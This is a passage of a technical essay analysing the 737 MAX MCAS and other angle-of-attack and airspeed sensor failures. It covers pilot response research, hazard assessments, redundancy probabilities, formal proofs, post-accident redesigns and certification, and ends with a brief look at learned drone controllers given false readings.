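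Most of these omissions make pilots perform better than they would in an accident, but some make them perform worse. The pilots flew alone, while an airliner has a second pilot who can read a checklist or notice a mistake. Only five of Landman's 20 pilots had flown mainly 737s, the aircraft on which the researchers had modelled the cockpit, so the others might have done better in a type they knew.

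### How much training can help

Boeing representatives told Senate staff in May 2019 that the MAX crashes were largely due to inexperienced pilots and would probably not have happened with crews trained in the United States. But two months later, the FAA test pilot took 16 seconds to respond, so American training does not ensure a quick reaction. Evidence does support the more modest claim that better training could prevent many of these failures.

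In the stall experiment, the same pilots did much better when they knew what was coming, so a lack of physical skill cannot explain their difficulties. The practice session was short, and Landman and colleagues acknowledged that fully proficient pilots might resist the effects of surprise. In Chen's experiment, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less on the number task (a correlation of −0.60). However, the experienced pilots were also older, and people who cope badly with emergencies may leave the profession early, so the correlation does not show that experience caused the difference.

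The type of training may matter more than the number of hours. Pilots who always practise the same emergency in the same order can learn to expect it without learning to recognise it. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that she had compared predictable simulator training with more varied and unpredictable training, with "very promising" results. She said variety forces pilots to work out what is happening, which helps them understand the aircraft better. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States already recommend including surprise in training for stalls and other loss-of-control situations.

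Researchers have also developed techniques to help pilots recover from startle and surprise. But experimenters had tested them only in simulators, according to *Recovery from startle and surprise*, which set out to fill the gap with a survey. Like the evidence about pilots' responses, the evidence for training therefore doesn't show how people behave when they are afraid for their lives.

Half of Landman's pilots did not push the nose down firmly or long enough in a simulated stall that they knew was coming and had just practised. Better training could lower that share considerably and would be worthwhile in itself. But if a course reduced the share of crews who respond too slowly to one in 20, that would still be 500 times the one in 10,000 that the earlier calculation allows.

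## Safety assessments and formal models of the same faults

Engineers assess a new aircraft function on paper before anyone flies it, so they can consider failures too dangerous to test in the air and don't have to wait for a fleet to build up flying hours. An analyst could have worked out from a few lines of MCAS's logic what the software would do if one angle-of-attack vane read too high. Boeing did assess an unwanted MCAS activation, but it placed the failure in a class that required little further analysis.

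### How a failure gets its class

In a functional hazard assessment, analysts suppose that each of a system's functions stops working or acts when it should not, without yet specifying a cause. They describe the effect on the aircraft and its occupants, then classify it as, for example, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing's documents called the relevant failure "uncommanded MCAS function", whereas the NTSB called it "unintended MCAS operation". The NTSB's wording suits the accidents better, because on both flights MCAS issued its commands as programmed.

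Boeing judged this failure to be major in the normal flight envelope. According to AirInsight, Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the elevators alone and could also use the stabilizer trim to relieve the load on the column.

The class assigned to a failure determined how closely Boeing had to examine its causes. Two further methods were required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects on the larger system. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An analyst using either method would have reached the single vane within a few steps.

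Boeing's reasoning was circular. It rated the failure as major because it expected pilots to cope, and that rating meant it did not have to do the analyses that might have shown what the pilots would face. AirlineRatings reports that, because of the lower rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5° of stabilizer movement or repeated false activations in the simulator. On paper, MCAS also met the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, because Boeing had rated this failure only as major.

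Boeing had originally limited an activation to 0.6°. Indonesian investigators found that under the higher limit, the stabilizer moved much further than the original safety assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). At the rate of the version that airlines flew, a 0.6° movement would have taken 2.2 seconds, less than the assumed pilot response time of four seconds.

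The higher limit was partly justified because Boeing needed it at low speeds, where each degree of stabilizer has less effect. A movement of 2.5° at one speed produces about as much force as 0.6° at twice that speed. But if the aircraft then accelerates, as Ethiopian 302 did, the stabilizer stays where MCAS put it and produces more force. Even the original limit of 0.6° needed an analysis of repeated commands, because four uncorrected activations would add up to 2.4°.

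KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) examines Boeing's assumptions about crews one by one. The investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and a redundant system.

### A fault tree for MCAS

In a fault tree, an OR gate joins events that can each cause the one above, and an AND gate joins events that must occur together to cause it. The probabilities under an OR gate add up if the events are rare, and those under an AND gate multiply if the events are independent.

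Suppose that the event at the top is the loss of a MAX after a false MCAS activation. Three things must coincide. A false high angle-of-attack reading reaches MCAS, the crew is flying by hand with the flaps up, and the crew fails to counter the nose-down trim. A bird strike, a workshop error or damaged wiring could each cause the false reading. If b, c and w are their probabilities, h is the probability of hand flying with the flaps up, and q is the probability that the crew fails, then

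P(loss) = (b + c + w) × h × q.

Hand flying with the flaps up is an ordinary part of a departure, so a cautious analyst would set h to 1. The outcome then depends on one equipment failure and the crew's response, so the design passes the single-failure rule only if the analyst trusts the crew to respond correctly.

Multiplying the failure rate of an angle-of-attack vane by the probability that pilots respond incorrectly is also a questionable way to estimate risk. A broken vane sets off confusing alerts, which make pilots more likely to respond incorrectly. Boeing's early simulator tests left those alerts out, so an analyst who took the probability of pilot error from those tests would have understated the risk.

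A fault tree is good at finding single failures. It is worse at finding faults that depend on timing, because its branches normally record whether an event happens, not when. Timing of this kind didn't matter in the MCAS accidents, but on Qantas 72 the false angle-of-attack spikes did harm only when two of them came 1.2 seconds apart. An analyst who wrote "ADIRU sends a false angle" in a box of the tree would have concluded that the voting logic would reject it.

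### The certification review

In 2019 the FAA asked a panel of specialists, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, chaired the panel, which had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. They met for four weeks and spent two weeks on Boeing's certification documents. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents their findings and includes recommendations on which the members did not have to agree.

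Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect comply with the regulations, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. Some of the design rules for the MAX dated from 1967 and others from after Boeing's application.

The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or human factors. On the MAX, a faulty vane affected MCAS, the stall warning, the displayed airspeed and the autothrottle. Assessing each system by itself would have missed much of what the crew experienced. The panel recommended that authorities evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft,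 including its flight and maintenance crews.

Hart argued more broadly in his covering letter that as systems grow more complex, regulations become less likely to cover every scenario, and complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety". He said fail-safe design should come first, with as little reliance on pilots as possible. He also noted that Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, test manoeuvres in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn, and had then adapted it to reduce the nose-up tendency at low speeds, a change that made a fairly benign system much more aggressive.

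Responsibility for missing that change is harder to divide. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to designated employees of the manufacturer. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's proposals properly. It also cited "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did the delegated work. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. In the letter, Hart is more careful and only asks whether poor communication was partly responsible. Either way, the FAA could not correct a hazard class if it did not know how much the function had changed.

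### Relying on crews after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring MAX operators to add a procedure for runaway stabilizer trim to the flight manual, as JATR recounts. The directive did not change the software, so for the time being the FAA relied on crews to recognise the fault and follow the procedure.

Simple arithmetic shows how good the crews had to be. With q as before, if a fleet flies H hours a year and false activations occur at a rate f per hour, the expected number of crashes per year is

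H × f × q.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have 30 false activations a year if f, the rate of false activations, were 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the limit for a major failure. If one crew in 100 failed to cope, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every three years. To reduce that to one loss in a century, no more than one crew in 3,000 could fail.

The directive could lower q but not f. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, two of the three known flights with false activations had crashed, one of them after the directive. That record is very hard to reconcile with a failure share of one in 3,000.

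### What a second or third vane would add

A designer who cannot rely on crews has to lower f. Suppose that, during a one-hour flight, each vane has a probability f = 10⁻⁵ of failing in a way that makes it read too high. With one vane, a false activation is as likely as the failure of that vane. If MCAS compares two vanes and acts only when both read high, both have to fail, with probability f² = 10⁻¹⁰. If it follows two out of three, any of three pairs can cause a false activation, so the probability is about

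3f² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

These results assume that the vanes fail independently. Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a factor β (beta), the share of each sensor's failures that come from something that hits all the sensors together. The probability for two out of three then becomes roughly

βf + 3(1 − β)²f².

If β is 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the second is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so practically all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

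| Arrangement | Independent failures | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One vane | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Two vanes, both must read high | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three vanes, two must read high | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both the failure rate and the 5% are illustrative. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The redundant designs easily meet it in the middle column but exceed it by a factor of 500 in the last. Voting alone would meet the limit only if no more than one vane failure in 10,000 had a shared cause.

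The value of β depends on what causes the vanes to fail. A bird that hits the left side of the nose is unlikely to damage the right side as well, and a workshop error affects only the unit being serviced. Against the probable causes of the two MAX accidents, a second vane would therefore have helped nearly as much as the middle column suggests. A third vane adds little protection against water and ice, which can reach several vanes at once, as they did on XL Airways 888T.

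The formula also holds only if someone finds the first failure before the next flight. If a failed vane can go unnoticed for T hours, as the Lion Air vane did overnight, the average rate at which two of three vanes fail rises to about 3f²T. With checks every 100 hours, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 100 times the figure in the table, even if the failures are independent. A system that compares its vanes should therefore also alert mechanics when the vanes disagree.

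### Two sensors and two kinds of error

Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes makes false activations rarer, but it also makes MCAS more likely to stay off when the aircraft needs it. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, work out this trade-off from public information alone. They scale the angle of attack to run from 0 to 1 and let MCAS act above a threshold a. Each sensor gives the exact angle unless it is defective, which happens with probability p and makes its reading random, with every value equally likely.

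With one sensor, a false activation needs a defect and a random reading above the threshold, which has probability p(1 − a). A missed activation needs a defect and a reading below the threshold, with probability pa. Their published algebra for two sensors contains slips. The table gives the corrected results, with an example for p = 10⁻⁵ and a threshold four-fifths of the way up the range:

| Rule | False activation | Missed activation |
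|---|---|---|
| One sensor | p(1 − a) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ | pa = 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two sensors, both must read high | p²(1 − a)² = 4 × 10⁻¹² | 2pa − p²a² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 2p(1 − a) − p²(1 − a)² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ | p²a² = 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If one high reading from either of two sensors is enough to activate MCAS, missed activations almost disappear but false activations double. Requiring both readings to be high has the opposite effect. Bergstra and Burgess conclude that "using both sensors" has no clear meaning until the designers have decided which error they need to prevent. One high reading should be enough if MCAS protects the aircraft from stalls, because a missed activation could be fatal, but both should have to be high if MCAS only makes the controls feel right, because a missed activation is then a nuisance.

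They also considered a design that switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight whenever two sensors disagree. The probability of losing MCAS is then p(2 − p), or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. With three sensors, MCAS stays available as long as two of them agree, and the probability of losing it falls to p²(3 − 2p), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two sensors are already enough to stop a single bad reading from activating MCAS, so the main benefit of a third is that MCAS keeps working after one sensor fails.

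The model is very simple. It treats defects as random, but real ones seldom are. The Lion Air vane had a constant offset of 21°, and the Ethiopian one jumped to 74.5° and stayed near there. A vane that always reads high produces many more false activations than the formula predicts. The model also treats defects as independent, so the p² figures are too optimistic whenever ice or a washing crew can affect both vanes. Neither weakness changes the conclusion that designers have to choose between the two errors.

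Bergstra and Burgess used that point to question Boeing's redesign plan. Boeing proposed to turn MCAS off if the vanes disagreed, so it must have considered the aircraft safe without the function. But a single bird strike soon after take-off could then leave pilots flying a MAX without MCAS. They argued that either crews would need simulator training for this or Boeing would have to fit more sensors to make it rare. They have the stronger case on training, because a crew that has just lost a vane also has to deal with a false stall warning.

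They thought it plausible that Boeing had chosen a single sensor as a compromise, so that disagreements between sensors would not disable MCAS too often, but acknowledged that they had no evidence for or against this. If so, it was a poor compromise, since it accepted a dangerous error to avoid a mostly harmless one.

### A proof about corrupted sensors

A proof can establish that a particular kind of sensor fault will never get past a system's safeguards, whatever value the sensor produces, whereas a probability is an estimate of how often it will. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) presents a method for such proofs and applies it to MCAS. The paper is about attackers who tamper with sensors, but its model doesn't include how the tampering happens, so it also covers a broken vane.

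Their models, called hybrid programs, combine a controller's steps with equations for the physical motion. Each measured quantity has two variables, the true value x and the reading y. With a healthy sensor, the program sets y equal to x in every control cycle. To model a corrupted sensor, the researchers replace that step with one that can give y any value.

Xiang and colleagues call a system robustly safe if, whenever it is safe with healthy sensors, it is also safe with corrupted ones. This property compares two versions of one system, so a proof can leave whatever they share unspecified. This is very useful for an airliner, because nobody can yet prove that a complete model of the MAX, with its aerodynamics and its pilots, is safe. Xiang and colleagues left the aerodynamics, the pilots and even MCAS's commands unspecified, and modelled only how the angle-of-attack readings reach MCAS.

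In one formal model of the original design, MCAS uses the reading from one of the two angle-of-attack vanes. If that vane is corrupted, MCAS can receive any value, so the design is not robustly safe. MCAS chooses a vane again in every control cycle in the model, whereas the real software used the same vane for a whole flight, but in both cases it can use the faulty one.

The redesign adds a comparison of the left and right vane readings. If they are equal, MCAS uses them. Otherwise, it receives zero and does nothing. If at most one vane is false, at least one reading equals the true angle, so when the two readings agree, both are correct. MCAS therefore receives either the true angle or zero, whatever the false vane's reading, and the rest of the aircraft behaves as it would with those inputs.

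The proof needs to assume that only one vane is false, but the published model does not fully enforce this. In some runs of the researchers' program, corrupting one reading leaves both readings arbitrary, and two equal false readings would pass the comparison. The proof is sound if the assumption is made explicit, but it doesn't cover vanes that freeze together.

The result also depends on a second, less obvious condition. Their starting model already lets the readings disagree, so the version they assume to be safe includes cases where MCAS receives zero. The result therefore shows that if the aircraft is safe even when MCAS drops out, a single false vane cannot make it unsafe. Whether pilots can handle a MAX without MCAS is a question for flight tests and simulators, and Bergstra and Burgess arrived at the same question from the other direction. Using three sensors avoids this question.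 Xiang and colleagues showed, for an anti-lock brake with three wheel-speed sensors, that a majority vote always returns the true speed if at most one sensor is corrupted. The function then keeps working, so nobody has to assume that the vehicle is safe without it.

Real vanes also never agree exactly, so a comparison has to tolerate some difference d. A false reading within d of the true one passes the comparison, and MCAS may then act on an angle that is wrong by up to d. The method reduces the problem from any possible error to a small one, but engineers still have to show that an error of that size is harmless. On both accident flights, the vanes disagreed by far more than any sensible tolerance.

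### Software that did what its specification required

No investigation of the MAX accidents found that programmers had coded MCAS incorrectly. Bergstra and Burgess note that, in software standards, a component has a defect only if it fails to do what its designers promised. MCAS met its requirements as far as anyone outside Boeing could tell, so the fault may lie in the requirements. Johnston and Harris had concluded in 2019 that the case was too complex to call a software engineering problem. Bergstra and Burgess replied that looking for harmful interactions between functions is part of a software engineer's job.

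They proposed four candidates for where the development process might have gone wrong. Boeing may have misjudged the safety class. It may have made too little use of its experience with an earlier MCAS on its Pegasus tanker. It may not have justified such large and long stabilizer movements. And software engineers may have had no established way to check the central requirement, that a MAX should feel to its pilots like an earlier 737.

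According to public documents that Bergstra and Burgess relied on, Boeing developed the MCAS software to the level for hazardous failures, one step above major. Both ratings may be right, because the "major" rating applied to the normal flight envelope. If the absence of MCAS leads only to slightly different handling, the hazardous outcome must be a false activation. A false activation would then be more dangerous than the handling problem MCAS was meant to solve. A designer who noticed this would have had good reason to make MCAS weaker or to let it act only when both angle-of-attack vanes agreed.

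If the software worked as specified, responsibility for the flaw lies with the people who wrote and approved the specification, not the programmers. Complexity is a weak excuse for them, because one failed vane was enough to expose the flaw. Airbus has a better excuse for the A330's angle-of-attack algorithm, because a single faulty unit defeated it only through a rare coincidence of timing.

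## What was changed after the accidents, and what each change costs

The software had met its specification, so Boeing and Airbus mostly had to change the specification. They made the computers compare more sensor readings and filter them more strictly, and they limited what the automation could do with those readings. These changes make a dangerous command less likely, but several work by switching off part of the system and leaving the pilots to manage without it.

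### Two vanes instead of one

Each of the MAX's flight control computers now receives both angle-of-attack readings. According to FAA (2020), Boeing set the permitted difference at 5.5°, based on the sensors' tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The vanes differed by 21° on the Lion Air flight and by at least 59° on Ethiopian 302, so the new comparison would have caught both faults. What MCAS does now depends on the state of the vanes:

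| Vane readings | Response of MCAS |
|---|---|
| Both marked valid, within 5.5° of each other | Works normally |
| Both marked valid, more than 5.5° apart for longer than a set time | Switches off for the rest of the flight |
| One marked invalid by its ADIRU | Keeps working on the other vane |
| Both marked valid and in agreement, but both wrong | Acts on the false angle |

A tolerance of 5.5° lets smaller errors through, but another rule deals with most of them. The computer takes the middle one of three numbers: the left reading L, the right reading R and its own previous result M. In symbols,

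Mₙ = median(Lₙ, Rₙ, Mₙ₋₁), starting from M₀ = 0.

If the left vane is exact and the right one reads 4° too high, both readings are above the previous result whenever the true angle rises above it. The middle of the three numbers is then the left vane's correct reading. The result therefore never exceeds the highest angle the aircraft has actually reached, and the error cannot start MCAS by itself. If the right vane instead reads 4° too low, the result follows that low reading as the angle rises, and MCAS starts late. Boeing thus accepted late activation to avoid false activation, as Bergstra and Burgess recommended for a function that only makes the controls feel right. The FAA says more narrowly that the rule is meant to reduce the effect of a signal that oscillates slightly.

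MCAS can still rely on one vane. If an ADIRU detects an electrical fault and marks its vane's data as invalid, the computers have nothing to compare, and MCAS continues with the other vane. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That may be right for bird strikes on opposite sides of the nose, but less certain for careless maintenance of both vanes. A limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer is a better safeguard because it works regardless of what broke the second vane.

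### A limit on each activation

MCAS now activates only when the angle of attack rises from below a threshold to above it while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor's reading was already far above the threshold when the flaps came up, so the requirement that it start below the threshold would alone have kept MCAS off.

Using the electric trim switches no longer resets MCAS. It pauses while a pilot trims and may then continue, but its nose-down movements during one period of high angle of attack cannot total more than 2.5°, or less at high speed. MCAS cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold, when it also removes the nose-down trim it added, allowing for any trimming by the pilot.

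The computers also add up MCAS's movements of the stabilizer across separate activations, and switch MCAS off if the stabilizer gets too far from its position at the first activation. Boeing set this limit so that pilots can hold the aircraft level with the control column alone, without touching the trim or cutout switches. Previously, the sum of MCAS's movements, m₁ + m₂ + …, could grow without limit as long as the pilot kept correcting some of them. The limit still works when both vanes are wrong in the same way, which comparing them can't detect.

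In another new check, the two flight control computers compare their trim commands. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the faulty computer loses control of the trim. The standby computer is designed to use the same data as the active one for this comparison, so the check can stop a computer that miscalculates but not one that calculates correctly from a false reading.

### Flying without MCAS

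Switching MCAS off is a safe response only if pilots can fly a MAX without it, a question that Bergstra and Burgess left open, as did the formal proof. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) concludes from flight tests that the aircraft remains stable and can land safely without MCAS, although it needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stall and pitch handling. Boeing and the FAA also tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with and without MCAS.

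Losing MCAS has little downside, although switching it off also disables the Speed Trim System, which helps an aircraft in manual flight return to its trimmed speed. The same response would have a much greater downside on an Airbus, where the computers would be switching off stall protection.

The crew still has to deal with the false warnings and readings that a broken vane causes. Every MAX now displays "AOA DISAGREE", and the procedure for that alert refers pilots to the unreliable-airspeed checklist. In simulator tests, EASA found that the original checklist was too much work for a crew after a single vane failure. The revised version lets pilots stop the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, but that shaker then cannot warn them of a real stall. It also helps them find a reliable airspeed without looking up pitch and power in a table.

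EASA also prohibited the MAX from flying a class of high-precision navigation procedures because the agency's simulator tests had not fully shown that crews could fly them accurately enough after an air data failure. The MCAS redesign did not remove this weakness, so airlines lost access to some routes and approaches.

### Airbus drops the remembered angle

After Qantas 72, Airbus first issued a procedure for crews and later changed the software. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that on 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots how to switch off a faulty ADIRU. In December it amended the procedure in case the "off" lights failed to come on. After another occurrence on 27 December, it changed the steps again in January 2009 so that no other system would use the bad data. The procedure consists of pressing two buttons and turning a selector, and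 it went through three versions in less than three months. EASA made each version mandatory.

The new software still uses the average of vanes 1 and 2, but it no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds, the step that let a spike through on Qantas 72. The computers now also check whether the three readings are consistent and whether any of them is oscillating. If they find a problem, they reject the faulty air data source for the rest of the flight, and the warning system stops using it for stall warnings. Qantas had the interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. In 2011, EASA certified the later versions for all but one of the A330 and A340 models.

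The change fixes the flaw that let a single intermittent source pitch the aircraft down. But a source that gives faulty data for a few seconds is now excluded until landing, which leaves too few sources for a majority vote. A check for oscillation also doesn't detect a vane that has stopped moving, and two vanes frozen at the same angle still give matching readings.

### The "synthetic" angle of attack

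An even better fix would be to identify which vane has failed and keep its reading from every system, including the stick shaker. EASA got Boeing to agree to work on this for the MAX. In December 2022, the US Congress required a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system". Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes it as a third source of angle-of-attack data.

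Boeing describes five software monitors that check whether each angle-of-attack vane is behaving as it should. As the nose rises at take-off, a vane should swing briefly to a high value. Once the aircraft is fast enough, the vane should read close to zero. After a bird strike, the reading may jump to a very high value while the vane's heater loses current. If a vane fails a check, the system blocks its reading or replaces it with a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots which side is faulty.

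Each vane now has to pass a test of its own, which removes a basic weakness of having only two sensors. The damage on Ethiopian 302, including the lost heater current, very closely matches what the bird-strike monitor is designed to detect. The Lion Air vane, with its constant error of 21°, should have failed the test for a value near zero. A vane that froze at an ordinary angle later in the flight would be harder to catch, and none of the three monitors Boeing explains is obviously suited to it.

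A computed angle of attack would be a more direct check on a frozen vane, but it depends on other instruments. With the wings level and the air still, the angle of attack α is the pitch θ minus the angle γ of the flight path, and

sin γ = climb rate / true airspeed.

For example, an aircraft with its nose 5° up, climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and 250 knots, has a flight path angle of about 3.4° and an angle of attack of about 1.6°. A vane reading of 74.5° would then be clearly wrong. But if ice makes the airspeed read 100 knots, the computed flight path angle becomes 8.5° and the estimated angle of attack −3.5°, so an accurate vane would appear wrong by about 5°. A 10-knot updraught would add an error of about 2° even with perfect instruments. On the 737, the estimate also depends on the vane it is meant to check, because the ADIRU uses the vane's reading to correct the pressures from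 which it calculates airspeed.

By law, the deadlines for fitting the new system fall one year and three years after the 737 MAX 10's certification, according to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that new 737s must therefore have the system from October 2027, and existing MAXs by October 2029. Some MAXs may thus fly without it until more than ten years after Ethiopian 302. Boeing has to pay for the upgrades and, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, was already installing the wiring in new aircraft before the certification.

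### Better probes and a backup speed scale

In March 2009, EASA declined to require new pitot probes. After Air France 447 crashed, it required airlines to remove from their A330s and A340s the Thales model that the aircraft had carried. Better probes ice up less often, but all the probes on an aircraft still fly through the same cloud, so they can still ice up together. Incident records include an A330 that lost valid airspeeds even with the better-performing Goodrich probes. BEA's 41 recommendations after the accident also covered pilot training, simulators and cockpit design.

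Airbus also offers a backup speed scale that shows pilots whether they are flying too fast or too slowly without using the pitot tubes. It relies on angle of attack. In steady flight, lift equals the weight W, so the lift formula from the Amsterdam approach gives

v = √(2W / ρSC),

where C, the lift coefficient, depends on the angle of attack. The scale gives pilots something to fly by when all the airspeeds are false, but only if the vanes are right. If the scale had been using the frozen vanes of XL Airways 888T, it would have gone on indicating a safe speed as the aircraft slowed towards the stall.

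Airspeed computed from angle of attack can reveal a blocked pitot tube, and the reverse calculation can reveal a stuck angle-of-attack vane. Neither check helps when both sensors give false readings, which can happen in cold, wet air.

### Letting go before the stall

At Amsterdam, the autothrottle closed the throttles because of one false height reading. The most direct fix is software that compares the two radio altimeters. It already existed for newer 737s and prevents most but not all such false activations. Its minor drawback is that pilots have to close the throttles themselves when it blocks the retard mode during a real landing.

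Later changes addressed the autopilot's part in such accidents. Earlier 737 software kept raising the nose to follow the glideslope even below the speed at which the stick shaker starts. On the MAX, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stick shaker starts, if it is in a mode that does not protect the speed. The flight director bars also disappear, and normally stay hidden until the speed has recovered. This would have spared the Air France crew some misleading guidance. The FAA says these changes are unrelated to the two MAX accidents, while EASA says they came from simulator tests of the autopilot near the stall.

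This would have helped little at Amsterdam, because the stick shaker did not start until about 460 feet and the pilots took over within seconds. Also, if a broken vane falsely triggers the stick shaker, the aircraft may now lose its autopilot while holding a safe altitude, just as the crew begins a long checklist.

### Changes to certification

The FAA required that safe flight in the redesigned MAX not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. This was stricter than the earlier assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing also had to provide failure modes and effects analyses and fault trees, which the original "major" rating had not required. The FAA itself made every finding on whether the redesign complied with the rules, instead of delegating some to Boeing.

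In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how people interact with aircraft systems. The MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under all of these requirements, according to AVweb. US law also bars the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020. But Congress let the MAX 7 and MAX 10 keep the 737's older alerting system and instead required the angle-of-attack monitors and a way to silence false warnings. This keeps the cockpit familiar to 737 pilots, but it also preserves a system of separate alerts in which EASA had found several weaknesses.

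The Indonesian investigators suspected a gap between the rule on system failures and the rule on crew error, because manufacturers could satisfy each separately without considering what happens when a failure leads the crew to make an error. The FAA left this issue to future policy, although it examined both system failures and crew error closely for the MAX.

EASA had originally relied heavily on the FAA's work, and nobody had told it that MCAS was new or critical. After the accidents, it reviewed the whole flight control system independently. It checked Boeing's hazard assessments for six systems and found no unsafe condition, but concluded that the problems with MCAS's development "were not an isolated case". Boeing agreed to improve its safety assessments for the 737-10 and all later 737s. EASA also decided that pilots need one second, rather than the half-second used before, to recognise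 an autopilot fault near the ground, so it raised the minimum height for using the autopilot.

### Evidence that the repairs work

Nearly all the evidence on these changes comes from tests and analysis done before they were introduced. For the MAX's return to service, the FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and carried out about 50 hours of its own. Test pilots simulated failures in flight to check the new angle-of-attack monitors, which detected them. Boeing says the monitors would also have detected every failure it found in its search of past flights, but it does not say how often they would have rejected a working vane and so taken good data away from the crew. The same records could provide that figure.

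It will take much longer to tell from accident statistics whether the change worked. Before Airbus changed its algorithm, the fleet had only one pitch-down like that of Qantas 72 in about 28 million flight hours. It would have to fly about 84 million hours without another to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen.

The effects of the MAX changes are also hard to separate, because the software, wiring, procedures and training all changed together. EASA calls its requirements a package that is complete "only in its entirety". A clean safety record would support the package as a whole, but it would not show whether the vane comparison, the trim limit or the training was responsible.

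## Learned controllers and AI agents given false observations

None of the aircraft systems in these accidents used machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, the autothrottles, the stall protections and the voting algorithms, and those rules did not change in flight. Anyone with the specification could work out what MCAS would do at a reading of 74.5°. With a learned controller, a training program adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers until the controller performs well, and nobody writes down what it should do when a reading is absurd.

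The idea of being correct relative to inputs still applies to learned controllers, because it doesn't depend on how a controller was made. If a controller has trained only on true readings, its good results show only that it responds properly to readings that are true. Engineers can also include faults in the training, and several recent experiments have tried this.

### A good sensor that the software rejects

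Most of the recent flight experiments use quadrotors, small drones with four propellers. Researchers often train the controller by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error in a simulator and receives a score at every step. The trained controller is called a policy.

Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026), in *REFLEX*, flew a soft-framed quadrotor into a wall and tested whether it could recover in the air. The impact left the sensors working but gave the autopilot a false estimate of its own velocity. The autopilot, a common open-source one called PX4, predicts its velocity from inertial sensors and compares the prediction v̂ with an outside measurement z, which here came from motion-capture cameras. Roughly speaking, it rejects the measurement if

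|z − v̂| > c,

where c is a fixed limit. The rule keeps out wild measurements. But a drone that hits a wall at 5 metres per second reverses direction within tens of milliseconds, so its true velocity suddenly lies outside the limit. The estimate stays near zero while the drone drifts backwards, and the autopilot rejects one correct measurement after another. The Lufthansa A321's computers made a similar mistake when they rejected the one working vane because it disagreed with two frozen ones.

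The researchers added a learned policy that controls the drone for about a second after an impact. The policy uses acceleration, rotation rates, the direction of gravity and its own last command, but no estimates of position, velocity, heading or altitude. After 0.3 seconds, the recovery software resets the velocity estimate to match the outside measurement. The software returns control to the autopilot once the drone is nearly level and rotating slowly, and its estimate roughly agrees with new measurements.

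In training, 70% of the simulated flights began from states that the researchers had recorded after 47 real collisions. The rest began from invented states, some with the drone tilted by up to 120° or spinning faster than its gyroscope could measure. The policy scored points for being level and almost still, and lost 50 points for a crash. It then flew the real drone without further training:

| Impact speed | Recoveries with the learned policy | Recoveries with the ordinary autopilot |
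|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m/s | 9 of 11 | most trials, at about 3 m/s |
| 5.0 m/s | 19 of 22 | 1 of 14 |
| 6.0 m/s | 2 of 2 | not given |

The difference at 5 metres per second is far too large to be due to chance, but with 22 trials the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 97% (at 95% confidence). At 3 metres per second, the ordinary autopilot may do about as well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the recovery software also resets the velocity estimate.

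The recovery depends on the outside measurement being accurate. If the cameras had a constant velocity error, the reset would copy it into the estimate. The check before handing back control would then miss the error, because it compares the estimate with new measurements from the same cameras. The method therefore helps when software has rejected a good sensor, which differs from the MCAS failure, where the software relied on a bad one.

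### Missing readings

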